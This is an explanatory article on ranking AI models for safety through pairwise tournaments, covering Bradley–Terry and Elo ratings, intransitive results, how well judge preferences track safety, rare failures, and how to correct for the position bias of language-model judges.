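# Ranking AI models on safety by pairwise tournament: schedules, ratings and non-transitive results

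## What a ranking tournament for AI models consists of

A ranking tournament for AI models compares models two at a time and uses the results to rank them from best to worst. Suppose a developer has three language models, A, B and C, and wants to know which is the most honest. All three answer the same few hundred prompts. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt side by side, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the more honest one. After enough comparisons, the developer knows how often each model beat each of the others and computes a ranking from those results.

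The main alternative to pairwise comparison is to score every answer on its own, say from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. With comparison, judges don't have to agree on what a 3 means. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses comparison for this reason, because its website collects votes on chatbots from the general public and it is hard to hold so many people to one grading standard. But the results are only relative. The winner of a harmlessness tournament has done better than the other entrants, but all of them, including the winner, may still be unsafe.

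### The four parts

Whoever runs such a tournament has to settle four things: the match, the judge, the schedule and the rating rule.

A match is one comparison of two models that yields a win, a loss or a tie. The literature also calls it a "battle" or a "vote". In the honesty case, a match consists of one prompt and two answers. In other safety tournaments, one model attacks and the other defends, or both play a game that rewards lying.

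The judge decides the match. It can be a person, another AI model, or a fixed rule, such as a check on whether an attacker extracted a password.

The schedule determines which models meet and how often. In a balanced round-robin, A, B and C meet each other equally often. Alternatively, B and C might each meet only A, which then serves as a fixed baseline.

The rating rule turns the match results into one number per model, and these numbers determine the ranking. The simplest rule uses the share of matches each model won.

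Chatbot Arena has all four parts, though it ranks models on general preference and not on safety. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the same user judges them by voting for one answer or pressing "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The schedule changed within days of the opening. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reports that the organisers first favoured the pairings they expected to be strong, then switched to drawing pairs uniformly to cover the field better. By early 2024 they were concentrating votes on pairs of similar performance, where the uncertainty was greatest. They had also changed the rating rule from Elo scores to Bradley–Terry coefficients, which Chiang and colleagues consider better for statistical estimation. The first leaderboard and one from 2024 therefore differ in tournament design as well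 as in the models they rank.

### A three-model example

Suppose A, B and C play a very large number of honesty matches without ties, with the results in the table below. Each cell of this win-rate matrix gives the share of matches that the row's model wins against the column's model.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 80% | 40% |
| **B** | 20% | – | 80% |
| **C** | 60% | 20% | – |

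In an invented example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The matrix contains a cycle, also known as an intransitivity. Whichever model the developer puts first, one of the other two usually beats it. These are long-run rates, so the cycle isn't due to chance. Different tournament designs will rank the three models differently, even though their answers stay the same.

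### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

Most of the rating rules in use on AI models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model in which every competitor has a single strength, and the gap between two strengths fixes the probability of a win. With *s* for strength, the formula is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds that i beats j equals sᵢ − sⱼ. The strengths are not observed, so an analyst estimates them by finding the values that make the recorded results most probable.

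If two models' strengths differ by 1.39, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.39)), which is about 1/1.25, or 80%. These are odds of four to one. The Elo scale multiplies strengths by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, so that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A gap of 1.39 is therefore about 241 Elo points.

| Strength gap | Odds | Stronger model wins | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
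| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 120 |
| 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 241 |
| 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 400 |
| 2.77 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 482 |

Only the differences between scores matter on this scale. Adding 100 points to every model's score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows leaderboard practice and adds 1500 to every score. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), an Anthropic study of behavioural traits, assigns zero to the stock reply "I can't help you with that." A score of 1100 in one tournament therefore cannot be compared directly with a score of 50 in another.

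Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that i beats k equal the odds that i beats j times the odds that j beats k. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this property, the transitivity of odds, to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good. In the example, A's odds of beating B are four to one, as are B's odds of beating C. A's odds of beating C should therefore be sixteen to one, which means winning 94% of their matches, but A wins 40%.

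Drawing one match from each pair also shows the misfit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three results can form a cycle by chance, but the two directions of the cycle are equally likely. With the example's win rates, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 38%. The probability of the reverse cycle is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 1.6%.

No choice of three strengths can reproduce the cycle among A, B and C. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n competitors have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, but the model has only n − 1 free strengths to describe them. Three AI models therefore have three win rates described by two free strengths, and twenty have 190 described by 19. Analysts use the Bradley–Terry model because this reduction lets them rank many competitors from few matches. The reduction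 also means that software will return a list of strengths even for A, B and C, and a reader who sees only that list cannot tell that the matrix behind it contains a cycle.

### Weak and strong transitivity

The relation "beats" is transitive if "i beats j" and "j beats k" imply "i beats k". Single matches depend partly on chance, so statisticians define transitivity in terms of win probabilities, with stricter and looser versions.

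- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** whenever i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, i beats k at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** under the same two conditions, i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two win rates.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) describes moderate stochastic transitivity, a condition between the strong and weak versions. If model A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the smaller of those two win rates. The strong version uses the larger rate instead.

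The Bradley–Terry model implies both the weak and the strong form. If i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then sᵢ ≥ sⱼ ≥ sₖ. The gap between sᵢ and sₖ is the sum of the other two gaps, and since neither of those is negative, it is at least as large as either one. A larger gap means a higher win probability, so i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k, which is the strong form. The weak form follows because both of those rates are at least one half.

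Given the two 80% results in the example, A should beat C 94% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, at least 80% under strong transitivity, and at least 50% under weak transitivity. A's actual win rate against C is 40%, which violates all three conditions.

If A had beaten C 60% of the time, the matrix would have satisfied the weak form of transitivity but not the strong form. The order A, B, C would then agree with every pairwise majority, but any Bradley–Terry strengths would still misstate some of the win rates. That is acceptable for someone who needs only the order, provided the rating rule produces that order, but not for someone who wants to use the ratings to predict how often one model will prove safer than another.

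Even under strong transitivity, one number per model may not be enough to reproduce the results. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of buyers who choose between two cars on fuel economy when the difference is large, and on comfort otherwise. Four cars are enough to produce choices that no single score per car can reproduce. A judge of honesty would choose in a similar way if they looked first for outright falsehoods and weighed overconfidence only when neither answer contained any.

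Published win rates can come much closer to the Bradley–Terry pattern than the invented ones above. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and contestant. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, and the observed rate was 72%. But language models' choices can also form full cycles. In a moral dilemma that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reproduces, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The dilemma compared people, not AI models, but the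 finding is relevant to any tournament that uses a language model as its judge.

### Origins, and the first harmlessness ratings

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785, before any of the rating rules existed, that majority votes over three candidates can form a cycle even when every voter ranks them consistently. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of paired comparison that uses the normal curve where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic one. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two usually give very similar fits. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician who wanted to rate chess players, published what is now called the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Arpad Elo's closely related system added a simple way to update ratings after each game, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) dates its official use in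 chess to the 1960s. Chatbot Arena brought the method to a wide public in spring 2023, with nine language models and about 4,700 votes in its first week.

Safety ratings of this kind are slightly older than Chatbot Arena. In April 2022 the AI company Anthropic published Elo scores for harmlessness and helpfulness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their responses at each turn, and the researchers fitted Elo scores to the resulting win rates. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful output than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

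*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) applied the same procedure to a new training method, in which an AI model supplies the judgements about harm, working from a short list of written principles. The researchers compared 24 snapshots (saved stages of models in training) and collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. This time they told the crowdworkers that when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection to the one that evaded the question. The harmlessness gap between the helpful-only models and the helpful-and-harmless models was much smaller than in the April paper. The researchers attribute this to the new instruction, which lowered the scores of models that gave canned refusals. They had also moved to a different pool of workers, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

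The December paper also reports a measure from outside the tournament, a scale of absolute harmfulness from 0 to 4. The helpful-and-harmless model became less harmful on this scale as training went on, even though its harmlessness Elo score fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the model had grown more evasive, which lost it matches without making its answers more harmful. A reader who saw only the Elo scores would have concluded that the model was becoming less safe.

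*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports a harmlessness tournament between three models: one with principles drawn from public input, one with a standard set of principles, and Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model whose score was set to zero. Paid raters in the United States made 500 comparisons for each of the three pairs. The standard model scored 22 Elo points and the public-input model scored 0. With a 22-point gap, the higher-rated model wins about 53 matches in 100, and the paper describes the difference as only just statistically significant.

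## Deciding what a match should measure when the trait is safety

A tournament ranks models by whatever wins matches. If judges pick the answer they like better, the ranking measures safety only to the extent that safety decides their picks. Preference and safety diverged in comparisons of Anthropic's 2022 models, where evasive answers lost harmlessness matches without being more harmful. The designer of a match therefore has to choose the question the judge answers, and then check that safety decides the outcome.

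### What clinicians' preferences measured

Medicine allows a detailed check because clinicians can both choose between two answers and say whether each is dangerous. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 matches from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate language models' answers to clinical questions. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries compared answers from 13 models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They chose the better answer overall and separately scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2. The researchers counted a score of −1 or −2 as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or was unsafe.

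The table shows the four most preferred and two least preferred of the twelve models whose scores the researchers tabulated. The preference score is a Bradley–Terry strength.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
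| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Of the twelve models, GPT-OSS ranked first on preference but had the highest harmlessness failure rate, while DeepSeek-Chat ranked third and had the lowest. Their strengths differ by 0.41, so GPT-OSS should win about 60% of its matches against DeepSeek-Chat, even though its answers failed on harmlessness 3.6 times as often.

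The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but this does not match its own table. The twelve models in the table give a correlation of about −0.06. Their rank correlation is also about −0.06, while the paper reports −0.64, and one missing model could not explain that gap in rank correlation. If −0.61 did describe preference strength and failure rate, it would also mean that preferred models tended to fail less, the opposite of what the paper argues. The figures in the table suggest no relation, though twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate one in either direction.

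Preference looks like a better measure of safety in the individual votes than in the model totals. Elhassan and colleagues examined 5,168 matches with complete scores, comparing each clinician's choice with the safety scores that clinician gave. The chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one on harmlessness in 4.0% of votes and on accuracy in 2.1%. It scored no higher on harmlessness in 46.0% of votes and on accuracy in 39.0%. In 19.8% of votes, it scored no higher on any available safety criterion.

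These rates imply that the two answers had different harmlessness scores in 58% of the votes, and that clinicians chose the more harmless answer in about 93% of those. Some of that agreement may come from clinicians scoring an answer generously because they already liked it. In the remaining 42% of votes, the harmlessness scores were tied, so clinicians must have chosen on other grounds.

Response length, clarity and completeness may explain many of the votes. A statistical model using only these three features predicted the votes slightly better than one using only harmlessness and accuracy (pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The two sets overlap heavily, since a model with all the features reached only 0.731. Completeness is also hard to call a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can make an answer harmful.

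Elhassan and colleagues then tried to correct the ranking by reversing the result of each match in which a clinician had preferred one answer but scored the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy. When they fitted the Bradley–Terry model again, several of the more cautious models moved up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. However, if the contradiction rates above hold for the whole data set, this correction reverses at most about 6% of the votes and does not change any match in which the safety scores were tied.

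The main weakness of the study is that the models faced different tasks. Clinicians in each specialty chose models relevant to their own work, and models that can read images received difficult image cases more often. On electrocardiograms, 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on who tested it. GPT-OSS received no image cases, so they cannot explain its 18.0% failure rate, but its mix of specialties might. For this reason, Elhassan and colleagues do not treat their figures as a safety ranking, and buyers should not use them as one.

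### Choosing the question the judge answers

Other studies also suggest that general preference can reflect qualities other than safety. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians over 12 models. In the 153 cases where clinicians gave a reason, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety.

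Deciding matches by user satisfaction can favor the less honest model. In the user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with hallucinations (confident but invented answers) than with refusals, so a model that admits it does not know would lose to one that makes something up. These matches would also reward the style of a refusal, since explaining infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Harmlessness has a similar problem, as *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

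Asking the judge which answer is safer helps, but it does not remove the influence of tone. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put that question to 11 language-model judges, using 2,303 pairs of answers on topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, they paired an answer with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology. The right verdict was a tie, since both versions contained the same harmful content. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, while Command R Plus called nearly all the pairs ties.

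In their other test, which was closer to a tournament, they added the apology to every answer from one of the two models being compared and measured the change in that model's win rate. The win rate rose by 10 to 15 percentage points with five of the judges and fell by 8 points with one. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Anyone running a tournament can easily repeat the test on their own judge, because it needs no new human labels.

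### Rare failures

A judge unaffected by tone still needs a difference between the answers to judge. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and model B to 0.5%, and that they fail independently. Over 10,000 prompts, the expected results are as follows.

| Outcome | Prompts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Only A fails | 99.5 |
| Only B fails | 49.5 |
| Both fail | 0.5 |
| Neither fails | 9,850.5 |

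The two models' results differ on only 149 prompts, or about 1.5%. To collect 100 informative matches, a developer would need about 6,700 prompts (100/0.0149). B would win about 67 of those 100 matches. That is enough to tell B from A, but the 95% confidence interval for B's share of wins would run from roughly 57% to 75%.

Real models probably don't fail independently, because some prompts are hard for all of them. In the extreme case, every prompt that makes B fail also makes A fail. Then only 0.5% of prompts separate the models, so it takes 20,000 prompts to get 100 informative matches, although B wins all 100.

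Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) met the same problem when ranking judges in *RankJudge*. A test item doesn't show which judge is better if every judge gives the same verdict on it, so they discarded 118 of 821 items. In the example above, a developer would discard 98.5%.

How matches without a failure are scored can affect the ratings more than the failures do. If the judge calls these matches ties and the rating rule counts a tie as half a win, B wins 50.25% of the points and leads by less than 2 Elo points. If the developer drops the ties, B wins 67% of the points and leads by about 120 Elo points. The answers are the same in both cases, and B fails half as often as A.

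Now suppose that the judge has to pick a winner every time, and prefers A's tone in 55% of the matches in which the answers are equally safe. A then wins 54.7% of all matches and leads by 33 Elo points, despite failing twice as often. It would not take a preference as strong as 55%, either. Let *d* be the difference between the two failure rates, and let A win a share ½ + *t* of the matches between equally safe answers. A loses a net share *d* of all matches through its extra failures, and gains a net share of about 2*t* through its tone. The less safe model therefore finishes first when

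*t* > *d*/2, approximately.

If *d* is half a percentage point, a tone advantage of a quarter of a point is enough, so A would need to win just 50.3% of the matches unrelated to safety.

Harder prompts make failures more common, so more matches are informative. If A fails on 30% of a difficult set and B on 15%, and their failures are independent, exactly one of them will fail on 36% of prompts, and 100 informative matches need only about 280 prompts. However, the developer then learns which model is safer on difficult prompts, and the order may differ on ordinary ones.

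### Average behaviour, worst cases and absolute levels

Whether difficult prompts are the right ones depends on the harm. For mildly misleading advice given to millions of ordinary users, average behaviour matters, and prompts should resemble everyday use. For instructions that would help someone build a weapon, one success may be enough, and the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. At 0.5% per attempt, it is 39%. A match that compares single answers to single prompts measures neither of these risks. A worst-case match has to give the attacker a fixed number of attempts and record whether any of them worked, as in the attack contests covered in a later section.

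Win counts also don't measure how bad a failure is. A model that gives slightly more careful answers than its rival on 99 prompts, but detailed poisoning instructions on the hundredth, would win 99 matches out of 100. A developer who cares about severe failures has to count them separately or run a separate set of matches for them.

No number of wins establishes an absolute level of safety. Two models that fail on 40% and 20% of prompts can have the same Elo gap as two that fail on 0.4% and 0.1%, depending on how the judge handles matches in which both models fail or neither does. One way to provide a reference point is to include a competitor of known quality. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark in which models propose hypotheses from case material, enters reference hypotheses drawn from expert documents as an anonymous competitor. For safety, the equivalent would be a model whose failure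 rate the developer has already measured. The rankings would then show whether other models beat it, but not how often they fail.

*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems without matches. It measures the percentage of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's rules and assigns one of five grades. The top grade, Excellent, requires at most 0.1% violations. The other four depend on the ratio of the system's violation rate to that of a reference system.

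| Grade | General rule | If the reference violates 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% violations | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate | above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | above 1%, below 3% |
| Fair | from 1.5 to below 3 times the reference rate | from 3% to below 6% |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

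Excellent is the only grade that does not depend on the reference. If the reference violated the rules 20% of the time, a system with 10% violations would still be Very Good. The later *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps these bands and uses the same reference to grade each system on ordinary prompts and under attack. Readers can see how far a system's grade falls under attack, which two separate rankings would not show.

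Verifying a fixed threshold also takes many prompts. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 independent prompts without a failure about 5% of the time, so a developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

### Comparing two answers or scoring one

The argument so far favours counting failures, but a judge still has to recognise them, and judges who see one answer at a time tend to use few of the available scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. Of 7,000 pairs of answers scored this way, 59.8% were ties. When GPT-5 saw both answers together, ties fell to 3.9%.

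The separate scores had tied 3,662 pairs in which the reference labels favoured one answer. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Landesberg also measured how much of the possible gain over random choice the judge captured when selecting the better answer, and that share rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These are general quality judgements, and the aim was to choose between answers to one prompt. Landesberg notes that coarser agreement can be good enough for ranking models over many prompts, where small differences can average out.

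Two other studies report a similar loss of detail. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) adjusts how strongly a model's answers express particular values. Changes that gave win rates of 55–65% in direct comparison barely moved scores on a 0-to-10 scale. In the scientific parts of *Before the Action*, 95–98% of scores were 4 or higher out of 5, so most models bunched near the top, while matches spread the same models over hundreds of rating points. That spread does not prove that the matches were more accurate, since Elo points and points on a five-point scale are different units. But when nearly all scores are 4 or higher, the scale leaves little room to separate good models.

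Pairwise judges have the opposite fault of tending to pick a winner even when there is no difference. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The answers tied in 85–93% of cases when the judges scored them separately, but in only 2–7% when the judges compared them directly.

Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing their facts. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of verdicts based on scoring each answer separately. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed sharply in the pairwise ranking but moved less in the score-based ranking.

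Landesberg's results are compatible with these. Reluctance to call a tie helps when one answer is better, as in most of Landesberg's pairs, but hurts when the answers are equally good, as they were by design in the instruction-following test. A harmlessness tournament between two well-trained models is much more like the second situation. In the earlier example, both answers are safe in 98.5% of matches, and a judge that calls only 2–7% of those matches ties will decide nearly all the rest on something other than harm.

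Style can still sway a judge that scores answers separately. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful answers as stories, and the share of unsafe answers that three safety judges missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) placed fixed text around 600 replies without changing the replies. Most of the eight judges' verdicts barely changed, but text that changed only the tone reversed up to 2.1% of the vulnerable judges' verdicts. That error is small in most settings, but it is about four times the half-point difference between models A and B, so when failure counts are this low, a person needs to check the flagged answers and a sample of the others.

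It is harder to say how much the choice of protocol changes a ranking, because few studies run both protocols on the same material. Tang and colleagues tested 21 language-model judges on 100 pairs of conversations in which one conversation contained a planted flaw. They ranked the judges once by their direct comparisons and once by their separate scores, which they converted into wins and ties. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 and a Kendall correlation of 0.66, where 1 means identical order. The Kendall value means that roughly one in six pairs of judges changed places. Because the study ranked judges by skill, it is only indirect evidence of how models would move in a safety tournament. *Before the Action* ranked the models that wrote the answers by quality, and its Kendall correlations between the two protocols ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 by subject area.

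Better calibration may close part of this gap. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment in which comparison lost its advantage once the researchers recalibrated the separate scores. The judge had ordered the papers well enough, but its scores were in the wrong place on the scale. A developer with some human-labelled answers can try the same correction before running a tournament.

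### When to use plain failure rates

Plain failure rates are better whenever a decision depends on how safe a model is in absolute terms, such as whether it is safe enough to release. They are also better when failures are easy to recognise, such as working instructions for a weapon, and most answers contain none. All models should then answer the same prompts, because differences in task mix can distort the rates, as they may have done in MOOVE.

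A tournament is worth running when the trait comes in degrees and most pairs of answers differ in it. For example, many answers are overconfident to some extent, and judges may agree on which of two answers is more overconfident without agreeing on a score for either.

For cases in between, the developer first decides on *d*, the smallest difference in failure rates that would change the decision. A pilot then estimates *t*, which is how far any model's share of wins departs from one half when the judge compares answers that have both passed a safety check. As a working rule, the developer should report failure rates if *t* is larger than *d*/2. If *t* is 10 points, at the lower end of what Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found for the five judges that most favored apologies, it could hide a difference of up to 20 points between two models' failure rates. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, *t*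 would have to be below a quarter of a point. Measuring it with a standard error that small takes about 40,000 matches, so the developer should count the failures instead.

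## Choosing judges and cancelling the effect of presentation order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Like a preference for apologetic answers, it can decide a match between two equally safe answers, and most matches in a harmlessness tournament may be of that kind.

### How order enters the ratings

One extra number in the Bradley–Terry model describes the effect. Call it γ, the order term. When the judge sees model i's answer first, the formula becomes:

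log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + γ

When the judge sees i's answer second, the last term is −γ. A positive γ means the judge favours the first answer it sees, and a negative γ means it favours the second.

Suppose two models are equally honest and γ is 0.405. The odds that the model shown first wins are exp(0.405), or three to two, so it wins 60% of matches. If the software always shows the same model first, a rating rule that ignores order gives that model a lead of 0.405 × 173.7, or about 70 Elo points.

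How presentation order distorts the ratings depends on which models go first. If a fixed baseline always goes first, every challenger's rating drops by the same 70 points relative to it. The challengers keep their order, but the baseline looks better than it is. If a round-robin shows models in alphabetical order, three equal models A, B and C would produce wins of 60–40 for A over B, B over C and A over C. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit then puts A about 47 points ahead of B and 94 ahead of C.

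Many judges have a larger order term than this. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted one for each of 15 language-model judges, using pools of 30 answers that contained known numbers of true and false statements. For nine judges, the term was larger than 0.405 in either direction. Ten judges leaned towards the first answer and five towards the second. Even capable models had large terms, with 1.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8 (the latter from a single pool). At that size, the first of two equal answers would win about 80% of the time. Both models still identified the best five answers perfectly in an experiment that showed every pair in both orders.

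A developer can't simply reuse a published γ for a judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found almost no order effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.05), but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model strongly preferred the second position when comparing summaries. Haiku chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the second.

The layout of the prompt can even reverse the direction of position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in 52% of pairs and whichever came second in 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout,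 the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A safety prompt has a similar structure, with a request or a list of rules and then two answers, so moving the rules could change which model benefits.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which answer is better. If so, position bias should be strongest when judges compare two well-trained models that are both nearly always harmless.

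Scoring answers one at a time does not entirely avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges scoring single answers against a rubric were biased by the order in which the prompt listed the possible scores.

### Comparing the remedies

Suppose model X is slightly more honest than model Y, with a strength gap of 0.2. X should win 55% of matches and lead by 35 Elo points. The judge has an order term of 0.405. The table shows the long-run result under different arrangements, assuming a judge's two verdicts on the same pair of answers are independent.

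| Arrangement | Verdicts per pair of answers | X's share | X's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 1 | 64.7% | 105 |
| X always second | 1 | 44.9% | −36 |
| Random order | 1 | 54.8% | 33 |
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | 54.8% | 33 |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as half a win each | 2 | 54.8% | 33 |
| Both orders, disagreement dropped | 2 | 59.9% | 69 |
| Order term estimated | 1 or 2 | 55.0% | 35 |

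**Random order** requires no extra judgments and prevents the reversal in the second row, but it leaves some noise because one model may go first more often by chance. This noise hardly matters when the order term γ is 0.405. Over 100 matches between equal models, the standard error of the win share is then 5.0 percentage points with random order and 4.9 points with exactly 50 matches in each order. When γ is −2.40, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues found for DeepSeek-chat, the standard errors are 5.0 and 2.8 points, so balancing the order exactly is worthwhile. Random order also doesn't show which individual verdicts would have changed if the answers had been swapped.

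**Averaging both orders** doubles the number of verdicts and balances every pair, but it understates the gaps between models. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under the order-term model, averaging never changes which of two models is ahead but always pulls their win rate towards 50%. The understatement is small in the table but large for a strongly biased judge. If the strength gap and γ are both 1.39, the better model wins 94% of matches when shown first and 50% when shown second. The average is 72%, which converts to a gap of 165 Elo points, compared with a true gap of 241.

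Averaged results also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With the same judge and three models spaced 1.39 apart, the averages are 72% for each neighbouring pair and 89% for the top model against the bottom one. Bradley–Terry predicts 87% for top against bottom, based on the two 72% results. The averaging created this 2-point difference, but an analyst could mistake it for a property of the models.

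**Counting a disagreement as a tie** gives the same totals as averaging the two verdicts if a tie is worth half a win. When X wins in one order and Y in the other, each model gets either one win from averaging or two half-wins from two ties. The results differ only if the rating rule treats ties another way. If it drops them, X has to win in both orders to score, and the odds multiply: exp(0.2 + 0.405) × exp(0.2 − 0.405) = exp(0.4). The order term cancels exactly, but the apparent gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. It doubles only if the two verdicts are independent, and verdicts on the same two answers usually aren't.

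Judges can also declare ties themselves. Zarei and colleagues tested whether this makes them more consistent by adding an "Equal" option to a plain request for the better summary. In six of eight settings, the verdict changed with presentation order more often, counting changes between a winner and a tie. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, the rate rose from 27% to 39%. Fewer of its verdicts reversed completely, but in 26% of pairs it named a winner in one order and a tie in the other.

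Allowing ties worked when the judge also had to write an analysis of each summary before comparing them on separate criteria. Compared with using the same criteria without the tie option or the analysis, order-dependent verdicts fell by 44–65% in all eight settings. However, fewer comparisons produced a winner. The judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons and called 51–67% equal both times. At those rates, getting 100 consistent winners takes about 340 to 1,120 pairs of answers, each judged twice. In a safety tournament, many of these ties would be correct, since both answers are often safe. The study measured only whether judges were consistent, so it is unknown whether people would call the same pairs equal.

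**Estimating the order term** corrects the strength gaps between models as well as their ranking. In the example, X's log-odds are 0.605 when shown first and −0.205 when shown second. Half their sum is 0.2, the strength gap, and half their difference is 0.405, the order term. This method needs no more verdicts than randomizing the presentation order, because the fit combines verdicts on different prompts.

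Estimating the order effect requires a suitable schedule. If X always goes first against Y and they play no one else, a 60–40 result could come from a strength gap, an order effect or any mixture, and more matches in the same order won't separate the two. According to Cai and colleagues, the order term can be estimated if matches connect all the models and at least one loop of matches has a nonzero total. The total is calculated by going round the loop, adding 1 for each match where the model reached first was also shown first and subtracting 1 for each of the others. Showing one pair in both orders creates such a loop. If every match is against a fixed baseline that always goes first, every loop totals zero.

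The alphabetical round-robin passes this test, since its loop A–B–C–A adds up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. But its estimate of the order effect relies entirely on the Bradley–Terry model being right. If the three models' results really are intransitive, part of that intransitivity will show up in the fitted order term. Showing at least some pairs in both orders avoids this reliance on Bradley–Terry. Position bias can also create apparent cycles, which a later section covers.

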